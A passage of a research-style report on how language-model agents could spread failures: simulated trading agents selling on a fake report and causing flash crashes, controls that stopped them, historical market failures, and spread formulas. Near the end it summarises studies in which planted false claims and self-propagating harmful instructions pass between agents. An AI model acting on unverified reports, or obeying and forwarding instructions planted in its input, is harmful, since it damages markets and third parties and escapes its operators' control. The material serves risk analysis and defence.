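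DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without the report, Luna never traded, Gemini often bought after a fall, and DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and its position was already losing money.

The researchers also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything on the fake Emulex press release of 2000. When shown a 2013 tweet from a hacked Associated Press account about explosions at the White House, Luna nearly always held its shares. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, but its answers often named the 2013 hack, and it sold in 96% when the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President". Gemini had apparently memorized the hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

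Wang and Saxena then put these decisions into a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100. The simulation covers an hour in one-second steps. Up to 800 agents hold 300 shares each and decide once every 240 seconds, at staggered times, using the probabilities measured for one of the models. Other traders buy when the price falls below $100, and each sale moves the price further when the market is volatile. The researchers ran each setup 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

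They tested three shocks. The first was the fake report. In the second, a large investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowered the price by 2.6% when no agents were present. In the third, someone sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which caused a 9.2% fall, about the size of the American crash of May 2010.

The fake report hardly moved a market without agents. It caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% with 200, and in every run with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. The models differed in the 2010-sized crash, where 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3% and 400 Gemini agents deepened it to 10.8%. Luna agents made no difference because they did not react to prices.

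It may seem odd that 300 agents with 90,000 shares crash a market that can absorb a sale of 120,000. The reason is how fast the shares arrive. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, so steady selling should lower the price by roughly

fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

The formula gives falls of $2.50 and $9.17 for the two large sellers, very close to the simulated falls. After the fake report, which reaches 14 out of 15 agents, 400 DeepSeek agents sell 112,000 shares in about four minutes. That is 467 shares a second, more than twice the rate of the investor who sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes. The formula gives a fall of $5.83 for these sales, but the simulated fall was larger, at 9.6%, probably because each agent's shares arrive all at once and sales move the price more as volatility rises.

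In one run that Wang and Saxena describe, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the false report, until the agents' orders arrived. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The slow agents left a gap before the crash, but nothing in the price showed that a crash was coming. To intervene in those four minutes, someone would have had to see the report, recognize it as false and know that hundreds of agents were about to act on it.

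Slower decisions reduced the damage from the 2010-sized crash. When the DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fell 35.9%, because more of them sold while it was still dropping. At 240 seconds the fall was half as large, but still almost twice as deep as without agents.

### What stopped the simulated crashes

American exchanges already pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far from its recent average. The price of a large stock cannot move more than 5% above or below its average over the past five minutes. If it stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. In 300 runs of the fake report with 200 or 400 agents, this pause never started. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

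Wang and Saxena also tested three controls that none of the reviewed designs fully provides. An order freeze stops the agents from trading for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. Hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and halt any agent that has lost 3% of its position. A news check lets an agent act on a report only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

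| Setup | Fake report | 120,000-share sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| News check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Together, the order freeze and hard limits prevented every crash that the agents had caused and removed the agents' effect on the 2010-sized crash. Both are automatic halts that require no decision from a person or a language model.

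A limit's design matters a great deal. When the researchers replaced the halt at a 3% loss with an order to sell the position, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of selling pushed more agents past their own limits.

Halts can also interrupt trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A freeze also keeps investors from selling, but this may not hurt them even when bad news is true. In runs where the stock really lost 8% of its value, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below its new value, and investors who sold near the bottom did worse than those who held on.

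### Spreading trades over several days

Limiting how fast agents can act on a decision is another way to weaken a common shock. Kohli tested this in a model of automated wealth management, using daily returns of 20 large American stocks from 1990 to 2022. Agents check each client's portfolio every day and sell shares when the market becomes volatile or the client's losses pass a limit. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases.

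When agents managed 5% of the market, spreading each trade over two days reduced that fall by 10%, over five days by 24%, and over ten days by 36%. Spreading out the sale gives the market time to absorb one part before the next arrives. Clients also did slightly better, since slower trades moved prices less against them.

Varying the rules worked even better. When Kohli gave clients different volatility targets and loss limits, so that their agents did not all sell on the same day, the fall shrank by 52%. Combining this with five-day trades and a cap on the agents' total daily trading cut it by 63%. Dividing the clients among ten equally large model providers made no measurable difference. In Kohli's model, agents' opinions mostly move money from one stock to another, while market-wide selling comes from the automatic rules.

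Kohli's model doesn't include human intervention, but slower trading would give people more time to intervene. After the first day of a ten-day sale, nine-tenths of the shares are still unsold, and staff can cancel the rest of the sale. Spreading out a sale gives a company far more time than using a language model that takes four minutes to respond.

### Whether real agents are more varied

The simulations support part of the objection that real agents will not behave like 400 copies of one trader. Real agents use different models and instructions, hold different shares and act at different times.

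Timing made the largest difference in the market simulation. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the fake report crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. The average cycle also rose from 240 to 330 seconds, so the drop may have come from more varied timing, slower decisions, or both. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs.

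Giving the agents different instructions made crashes less likely in small groups. When the agents played five kinds of investor, from a cautious retiree to a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 4% of runs, but 400 caused one every time. Mixing the three models helped in the 2010-sized crash, where the third of the agents that followed Luna ignored the falling price, but it did not help against the fake report.

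Using models from different companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems to. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more similar between more capable models, and two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only seven models, and the similarity may include sensible reactions to other information in the scenarios. But Wang and Saxena cite a much larger comparison, of more than 350 language models, that also found similarity between models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

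The simulations have other limits that matter at least as much. Wang and Saxena's market contains one thinly traded stock, and every agent owns it. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents. That is only 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and follow the same model. The agents' decisions came from only nine answers per situation, although a check with live calls to Luna gave the same results. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli's simulation also moves one day at a time, so it cannot show what happens within minutes. Both simulations use simple formulas for most other investors, who might in reality buy sooner or join the selling.

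The simulations show that a few hundred slow agents can cause a crash under plausible conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The Bank of England is running more simulations, which focus on herding that could make selloffs worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Breeden says the bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

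Records of real trades would be more convincing. A broker could compare what share of its agent accounts and of its ordinary customers sold in the minutes after a surprising report, and how closely each group's orders bunched together. False reports are the most useful cases, because everyone has good reason to sell on bad news that is true. The case for a common shock would be strong if agents sold together on false reports much more often than people did, and weak if the agents' orders went in both directions or arrived over several hours.

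Kohli shows how supervisors could extend this comparison across brokers without seeing any client's trades. Each broker scales its clients' trades to a common size and reports only the total. With 1,000 accounts, the squared total would average about 1,000 if they traded independently and a million if they always traded identically. An average of 250,000 would mean that the accounts behaved like four independent investors. Supervisors would need to calculate this over minutes as well as days. They would also need to include periods of stress, since agents that trade differently in a calm market may still all sell in a falling one.

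Supervisors could not predict the size of a crash from the similarity of agents alone. In 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that the correlation of agents' trades and the concentration of model providers barely predicted later market-wide selling. A measure that combined the size of swings in the agents' total trading with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained about 56% of the variation in that selling.

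Overload is easier to check because each company already has the evidence. It can record how many items its agents send for review, how long each item waits and how often reviewers reject one. It can also plant a few mistakes to see whether reviewers still catch them at the end of a busy day.

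## How long past market failures took, and what stopped them

The contrast between slow agents and fast trading algorithms rests on an assumption about the past: that trading crashes ran at the speed of single trades, so nobody could have stepped in. Official investigators have timed several financial failures closely enough to test it. Two of the failures below involved trading algorithms, and the third was a bank run, in which people made every decision. A simple measure for comparing them is

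ratio = duration of the failure ÷ duration of one action

where an action is one trade or one withdrawal. If failures ran at the speed of single actions, the ratio would be small, and it would be similar in all three cases.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk by more than half since the morning. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

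The company left the selling to an algorithm that ignored the price. It aimed only to make up 9% of the market's recent trading:

contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

This sale took about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that considered price and time.

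High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand at once, so they soon resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. If trading rose from 30,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute (round figures for illustration), the algorithm's sales target would rise from 2,700 to 5,400, even if no new buyers had appeared.

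The steep fall began at 2:41, and the price dropped about 3% in four minutes. It fell another 1.7% in the next 15 seconds or so, while high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The last plunge took about half a second, and its final 6 points took 5 milliseconds, according to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010). Donohue was chief executive of CME Group, which ran the futures exchange.

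At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had built this automatic halt for cases where stop orders trigger one another. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so one sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause the exchange accepted new orders but did not match buyers with sellers. Buyers came back, and within three minutes of reopening the price had risen about 40 points, or almost 4%.

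The fund company's algorithm kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, averaging 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at well over twice that rate, while the price was rising. So if the pause helped, it must have done so by giving buyers time to return. The regulators credit it with this, and the timing fits, but a single case cannot rule out that buyers would have returned anyway.

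Individual stocks took longer to recover, and their recovery depended on people. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real, how much the firm could lose and whether the exchanges might cancel trades afterwards. Some firms stayed out of the market, while others traded by hand and could not keep up with almost ten times the usual volume. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

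Trained staff at their desks, with their own systems already halted, needed up to 15 minutes to respond. The steep fall in futures lasted less than four and a half minutes, so people responding at that pace would not have stopped it.

The firms' own automatic pauses also worsened the falls in individual stocks. Each pause protected one firm but removed a possible buyer while sellers carried on, whereas the futures pause stopped buyers and sellers together. A halt on one exchange could fail for a similar reason. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10, but the shares fell to one cent at 2:47:54. Donohue attributes this to orders moving to other exchanges. As head of a futures exchange, he had an interest in blaming the stock market's rules, but his explanation fits the sequence of events. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered, because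 the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10% and the threshold at that time of day was 20%.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash and traded that day as they had on the previous three trading days. If so, their speed alone cannot explain why the market crashed on 6 May and not on 5 May. The large sale and the shortage of buyers are better explanations.

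### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges, but missed the eighth. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

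Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them until the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares bought so far, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new software then reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When an order with that signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders, because it never registered that the customer's order was complete.

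The first sign of Knight's fault came at 8:01 am on 1 August, when some early orders triggered an automatic email to a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". Another 96 emails followed before the market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost Knight any money. But Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff did not usually read them.

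After the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty code. Over about 45 minutes they led to more than 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

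Senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened, but nobody could quickly trace them because they appeared in an account that collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Nobody used the 97 emails to find the cause, even after the trouble had begun.

The technicians searched for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held the old code, so new orders now activated the old code on all eight servers instead of one.

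Knight's staff could have disconnected the servers from the exchanges before understanding the problem, though this would have interrupted good orders along with bad ones. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and no automatic halt covered these servers. The staff had to stop the orders themselves, and did so after most of an hour.

An automatic limit would probably have acted almost at once. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but it had not connected the limit to the servers. On average, the unwanted positions grew by

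$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million a second

At that rate the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Even if the positions had grown at a tenth of that rate at first, a limit connected to the order system would have stopped the orders in about eight seconds. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

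### The run on Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed without any algorithm malfunctioning. It served technology start-ups and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so most of its customers' money was at risk if it failed. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors took this as a sign of distress, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

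The next day, depositors tried to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, nearly a quarter of all deposits, according to California's banking regulator, the DFPI (2023). The bank's former chief executive said it took ten hours, or about $1 million a second (Fortune, 2023). Hewlett (2023), the head of the DFPI, told the Senate that the bank's cash balance was about $958 million below zero by the end of Thursday. The bank expected depositors to withdraw more than $100 billion on Friday.

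Federal Reserve staff worked with Silicon Valley Bank through Thursday afternoon and evening and Friday morning to arrange collateral for emergency loans, according to Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023). The bank had not tested this kind of borrowing in 2022 and lacked the necessary arrangements. The California regulator closed it that Friday morning. The Federal Reserve judged that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its closure more orderly.

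Earlier warnings had not led to a timely response either. Federal supervisors spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement measure, to address weaknesses in the bank's management and risk controls, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) compares the run with earlier ones, most of which took much longer. But by 1977 a bank could already wire money in a few minutes, and large companies were soon sending such orders from their own computers, so the speed of a withdrawal does not explain the speed of the run.

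| Bank | Year | Share of deposits or funding lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 1984 | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | 2008 | 10.1% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | 2008 | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 2023 | 25% | 1 day |
| Signature Bank | 2023 | 20% | 1 day |

Continental Illinois is the best comparison for Silicon Valley Bank, because insurance covered little of either bank's deposits. Continental lost about 3% of its funding a day, while Silicon Valley Bank lost 25% in one day. The St. Louis Fed estimates that newer technology saved smaller depositors some hours, or a day or two at most, and puts more weight on who the depositors were. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had the same investors, who advised them to withdraw their money, and the customers stayed in touch throughout the run. Barr (2023), the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, told senators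 in *Bank Oversight* that they had "essentially acted together". Five runs are too few to separate the effects of technology and shared connections with much confidence, but slower ways of withdrawing money clearly did not prevent a fast run.

The run on Signature Bank consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each. A clerk checking them one by one would have found customers asking for their own money. The danger was visible only in the total, as it was with the fan company's order split among 300 suppliers.

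Officials had more success in stopping the panic from spreading to other banks. On Sunday 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at both failed banks, and the Federal Reserve set up a new lending programme for the rest. Weekend office closures slowed the officials, but also gave them more time because most large transfers had to wait until Monday. Another bank, First Republic, still lost 57% of its deposits over one to two weeks.

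### The three failures on one clock

The table compares the three failures, using a rough estimate of one millisecond per trade for both trading cases. In 2010 the final 6 points of the fall took only 5 milliseconds, and Knight's system averaged one trade every 0.7 milliseconds. The five minutes for a withdrawal includes the time to send the money but not the time to decide to send it.

| | Crash of 2010 (futures) | Knight Capital | Silicon Valley Bank |
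|---|---|---|---|
| First fault | 2:32 pm: sale that ignores the price | Late July: technician misses one server | From 2017: bank repeatedly exceeds its own limits on interest-rate risk |
| First sign | 2:41 pm: steep fall begins | 8:01 am, 1 August: first warning email | 8 March: bank announces its loss |
| Decision | None by a person | Staff try a wrong repair, then stop the orders | Regulator decides the bank is insolvent |
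| Stop | 2:45:28 pm | About 10:15 am | Morning of 10 March |
| From first sign to stop | 4 min 28 s | 2 h 14 min | About two days |
| Duration of the failure | 13 min 28 s | 45 min | 8 h |
| Duration of one action | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 5 min |
| Ratio | About 800,000 | About 2.7 million | About 100 |
| Ended by | Automatic rule | People | People |

The duration starts with the large sale in the 2010 crash and with the market's opening at Knight. For Silicon Valley Bank, it covers the Thursday of withdrawals. Counting only the steep fall in 2010 would change that crash's ratio to about 270,000, and including the recovery of single stocks would change it to about 1.7 million. If a depositor took an hour to decide and send the money, the bank's ratio would fall to about 8. Under any of these choices, the ratios for the trading failures remain much higher than the bank run's.

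Both trading failures lasted hundreds of thousands of times as long as a single trade, so the assumption that trading crashes ran at the speed of single trades is wrong. Slower actions also did not lengthen failures in proportion. A withdrawal took about 300,000 times as long as a trade, but the bank run took eight hours, about 36 times as long as the 13-minute crash. If the run had been longer than the crash by the same factor as a withdrawal was longer than a trade, it would have lasted more than seven years.

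The length of each failure depended on other things. In 2010, a very large sale took time to use up the available buyers. Silicon Valley Bank lasted until its cash ran out, which happened quickly because so many customers left together. Knight's failure had no natural end, and it lasted 45 minutes because the staff took that long to stop it. They had less time than that to prevent serious harm, since at the average rate of loss Knight would have lost $50 million after five minutes.

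Speed still greatly affected the size of the damage. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, and the losses became ruinous only because there were millions of trades. A single agent that needed 20 seconds per trade and made them one after another could have completed just 135 in the same 45 minutes. This supports the view that slow agents are safer, but only for failures made up of many small actions. The fan company's failure involved only a few oversized orders, and 1,600 actions were enough at Signature Bank.

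Slow actions also help only if people use the extra time. Emails warned Knight's staff 89 minutes before the first bad trade, and staff then had another 45 minutes when they could see that something was wrong. They failed to stop the trading sooner because they overlooked the emails, could not trace the trades and had no rule for disconnecting the system. Replacing the system with an agent that took a minute per step would not have fixed any of these problems.

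### The failures that nobody investigates

All three failures are famous because nobody stopped them in time. If a clerk notices a faulty program and switches it off after two minutes, no regulator writes a report. Knight itself had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC described it only in its order on the much larger failure of 2012. Three cases chosen this way cannot show how often people stop failures in time, or how fast a failure has to be before they usually can't.

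These crashes also provide little evidence about how reliable automatic halts are. The market recovered after one five-second pause, but separate pauses by many trading firms contributed to a shortage of buyers. A fair assessment would also have to count halts that interrupted healthy trading, which are missed by looking only at famous crashes.

The records are also uneven. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying most of the findings. The Federal Reserve (2023) limited its main analysis of Silicon Valley Bank to events up to 8 March, so it only outlines the run. The Federal Reserve has since hired outside reviewers to examine the events again, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Orders Review of 2023 SVB Collapse*.

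Language-model agents played no part in any of these events. An agent that reads its own results might detect that it is repeating itself, which Knight's old code could not do. Agents can also monitor the news all day and start to act within seconds, while depositors had to hear the news and decide what to do. To find out which difference matters more, companies would need to record when the first sign of each failure appeared, when someone noticed it, and when and how the activity stopped, even for small failures.

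## How delay per step and number of contacts set the speed of spread

The three market failures did not unfold at the speed of a single trade or withdrawal. For failures that pass from one agent to the next, a short formula gives the speed of spread from the generation time, g, and the fan-out, R. The generation time is how long the fault takes to pass from one agent to the next, and the fan-out is the average number of further agents to which each affected agent passes it. The formula does not apply to common shocks.

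### The growth formula

Suppose a fault starts in one agent and the fan-out is 3. After one generation time the fault reaches 3 more agents, after two it reaches another 9, and after three another 27. The nth generation therefore contains R^n newly affected agents, and it arrives after n × g. To find when a generation reaches size N, set R^n equal to N and take logarithms:

n = ln N ÷ ln R

t = g × ln N ÷ ln R

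With N = 2, the same formula gives the doubling time, g × ln 2 ÷ ln R.

For 10,000 agents and a fan-out of 3, n is ln 10,000 ÷ ln 3, or about 8.4 generations. The fault reaches all 10,000 agents in about 4.2 minutes if each generation takes 30 seconds, and in about 25 seconds if each takes 3 seconds.

| Fan-out | Generations to reach 10,000 | g = 3 s | g = 30 s | g = 400 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
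| 1.1 | 97 | 4.8 min | 48 min | 10.7 h |
| 1.5 | 23 | 68 s | 11 min | 2.5 h |
| 3 | 8.4 | 25 s | 4.2 min | 56 min |
| 9 | 4.2 | 13 s | 2.1 min | 28 min |

If each generation takes ten times as long, so does the spread. The time to spread is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the fan-out, so raising the fan-out from 3 to 9 only halves it. To cancel out a tenfold delay, the fan-out would have to rise from 3 to 3^10, or about 59,000. People who trust in slow agents are therefore right that a large number of contacts does not make up for slowness. But a tenfold delay would still lengthen a 25-second spread to only about four minutes.

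Reducing fan-out slows the spread much more when fan-out is close to 1. Cutting it from 9 to 3 doubles the time a failure takes to spread, while cutting it from 1.5 to 1.1 more than quadruples that time.

### Many steps in one generation

The generation time, g, covers every step an agent takes between picking up a fault and passing it on, so it can be much longer than the latency of one step. In that time the agent may read an order, check stock, compare suppliers and fill in forms. If this takes 40 steps of 10 seconds each, g is 400 seconds, and the fault takes about 56 minutes to reach 10,000 agents.

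Waiting for people lengthens g further. If every firm also had to wait 40 minutes for a manager's approval, g would be 2,800 seconds and the spread would take 6.5 hours.

Requiring approval at only some of the firms helps much less. Suppose each agent passes the fault to three others, and one of those three has to wait for approval. The fault would reach 10,000 agents in just under 90 minutes, because it keeps multiplying through the two that do not wait. An estimate based on the average generation time, 1,200 seconds, would be too long, at 2.8 hours.

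The formula can also show how slow agents would have to be for people to keep up. The fan company's staff needed 70 minutes to respond. If they want to stop a fault before a generation exceeds 100 agents, they need

g = 70 minutes × ln R ÷ ln 100

With a fan-out of 3, each generation would need to last about 17 minutes. Agents that take 40 steps of 10 seconds each are too fast, because they pass the fault on in less than seven minutes. With a fan-out of 1.5, each generation would need to last only about six minutes, so the same agents would be just slow enough.

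### When the spread stops

If the fan-out is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the fault dies out. Counting the agent where it started, it affects on average

total = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

agents, which is 4 for a fan-out of 0.75 and 10 for a fan-out of 0.9. The generation time then affects how long the failure lasts but not how many agents it reaches. Halving a fan-out of 3 to 1.5 makes the spread take 2.7 times as long, and halving it again to 0.75 ends it.

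A fault with a high fan-out also slows down eventually, because it runs out of targets. When half of all agents already have the fault, about half of the contacts that would have passed it on are wasted. With a fan-out of 3, each affected agent reaches fewer than one new agent once two-thirds of them have it. Researchers who study computer worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) describe this with the logistic equation:

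growth of i per hour = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of the population, and β is the number of computers that one infected computer would infect per hour if all the others were still healthy. Growth is exponential while i is small and slows once about half of the population is infected.

Firms in a supply chain may run out of new firms to affect sooner than this equation suggests, because the equation assumes random contacts. If three motor makers buy from the same two wire makers, the third motor maker has no new supplier to affect.

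### Two computer worms

We can check the exponential growth that the formula predicts against two well-documented worms. Code Red spread on 19 July 2001, and *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red.

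Growing from one computer to 359,000 takes 18.5 doublings. At 37 minutes per doubling, Code Red would have needed 11.4 hours, which fits the observed time if the worm slowed down as targets became scarce. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, which takes 16.2 doublings and would have taken 2.3 minutes. Its scanning peaked after just under three minutes, but it needed up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines because its own traffic had clogged the networks. Exponential growth therefore describes only the early phase well. This comparison gives no information about g and R separately, because an infected computer keeps looking for victims and has no fixed fan-out.

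Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer mainly because it had to wait for a reply or a timeout after contacting each address. It could contact many addresses in parallel, but only up to a limit. Slammer fitted into a single small packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, at first about 4,000 a second on average. The number of machines infected by Slammer doubled about 260 times as fast, even though there were probably fewer vulnerable machines for it to find. This is strong evidence that delay slows a spreading failure.

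Code Red gives less reason to expect that people will use the extra time well. The table compares both worms with agents that have a fan-out of 3.

| What is spreading | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 s |
| Fault between agents, g = 30 s | 19 s |
| Fault between agents, g = 400 s | 4.2 min |
| Fault between agents, g = 2,800 s (with approvals) | 29 min |
| Code Red | 37 min |

Code Red doubled more slowly than any of the agent examples, including the one in which every firm waits 40 minutes for a manager. Administrators had hours to act, and some blocked the worm's traffic by hand, which protected parts of the internet but did not stop the spread. Many sites began filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour, long after that worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine.

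Comparing firms that trade with each other to Code Red's victims is somewhat unfair to the firms. The victims were strangers with nobody in charge, whereas a supplier knows which customer sent an order and can call that customer.

### How fast containment had to be

In 2003, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations in *Internet Quarantine* to work out how quickly defenders would have had to react to a computer worm. They modelled 360,000 vulnerable computers and a worm that tried ten random addresses a second from each infected machine. They measured reaction time from a machine's infection until every other computer was informed and could block the worm. They counted a defence as completely effective if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of the vulnerable computers caught the worm within 24 hours.

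Blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. Filtering out all traffic that contained the worm's code worked with any reaction time under two hours.

The 20 minutes follow from the worm's speed. There are 2^32 possible addresses, so an infected machine finds a vulnerable one on average every

2^32 ÷ (10 × 360,000) = 1,193 seconds, or about 20 minutes

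If defenders block each infected machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the worm dies out. A filter allows more time because it can block every copy at once using a single description of the worm, so the description only has to arrive before the worm has infected too many machines.

The same difference would apply to agents. Staff who switch off affected agents one at a time have to reach each agent before it passes the fault on. If they can instead describe the faulty order precisely enough for every firm to reject it, they only need to do so before the failure grows large. An ordinary-looking order at a normal price, like the one from the fan company, would be hard to describe that precisely.

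Faster worms left much less time to react. At 100 attempts a second, keeping the worm below 10% of machines meant reacting within 3 minutes with blocking or 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes. These limits are somewhat stricter than those for the real Code Red, because the simulated version, at ten attempts a second, would double about every 14 minutes, while the real one doubled about every 37.

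These estimates are also too optimistic because they assume that every computer takes part in the defence. The 100 largest internet networks covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines. When only those networks filtered traffic, a worm making 100 attempts a second still infected at least 18% of the machines, however quickly the networks reacted. A fast response by most firms may therefore not be enough if the rest keep passing the fault on.

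Chance also affects the speed of spread. After four hours without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55% of machines on average, but at least 80% in the fastest 5% of runs. A company that plans for the average will therefore sometimes respond too late.

### Faults passing between language-model agents

Experiments with language-model agents have mostly measured the chance that a single contact passes a fault on. Fan-out depends on this chance and on how many contacts an agent has:

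R = contacts × chance that a contact passes the fault on

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how ordinary errors spread by planting one false claim in teams of agents that build on each other's text and fitting a model to its spread. The chance that one agent's output led another to rely on the claim in the next round ranged from 37% to 92%, depending on how the team was organized. An agent that had adopted the claim dropped it in at most 2.5% of rounds. By the end, the claim had reached 82% to 100% of agents.

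In their model, an error grows at first if

β × ρ > δ

where β is the chance of passing it on, ρ measures how densely the agents are connected, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. This is the same kind of threshold as a fan-out of 1. Because δ was so small, the errors passed it easily. But these agents worked on a shared task and had little reason to doubt their teammates, while a supplier has good reason to check a customer's order.

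*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful instructions that tell each agent to pass them on, in 2,250 trials with agents based on five models. The instruction took hold, ran and spread again in 40% of trials with the most resistant model and 84% with the least resistant. Assuming that each agent meets five others per cycle, the paper estimates a fan-out of 2.0 to 4.2. At the higher value, it projects that infections among 40,000 agents would approach their maximum in seven to eight cycles, which is consistent with the 7.4 cycles given by the growth formula.

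They also published a log with clock times. An affected agent sent the instruction at 14:32:50, and the recipient forwarded it at 14:34:45, almost two minutes later. If every cycle took that long, 7.4 cycles would last about 14 minutes. This estimate is rough because it uses a single log and the five contacts are an assumption. The agent also spent part of the two minutes waiting for somebody new to join the chat, which could take hours in a quiet chat.

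In the projection, between 37% and 58% of the population would remain affected even if operators repaired half of the affected agents in every cycle, because repaired agents could pick up the instruction again.

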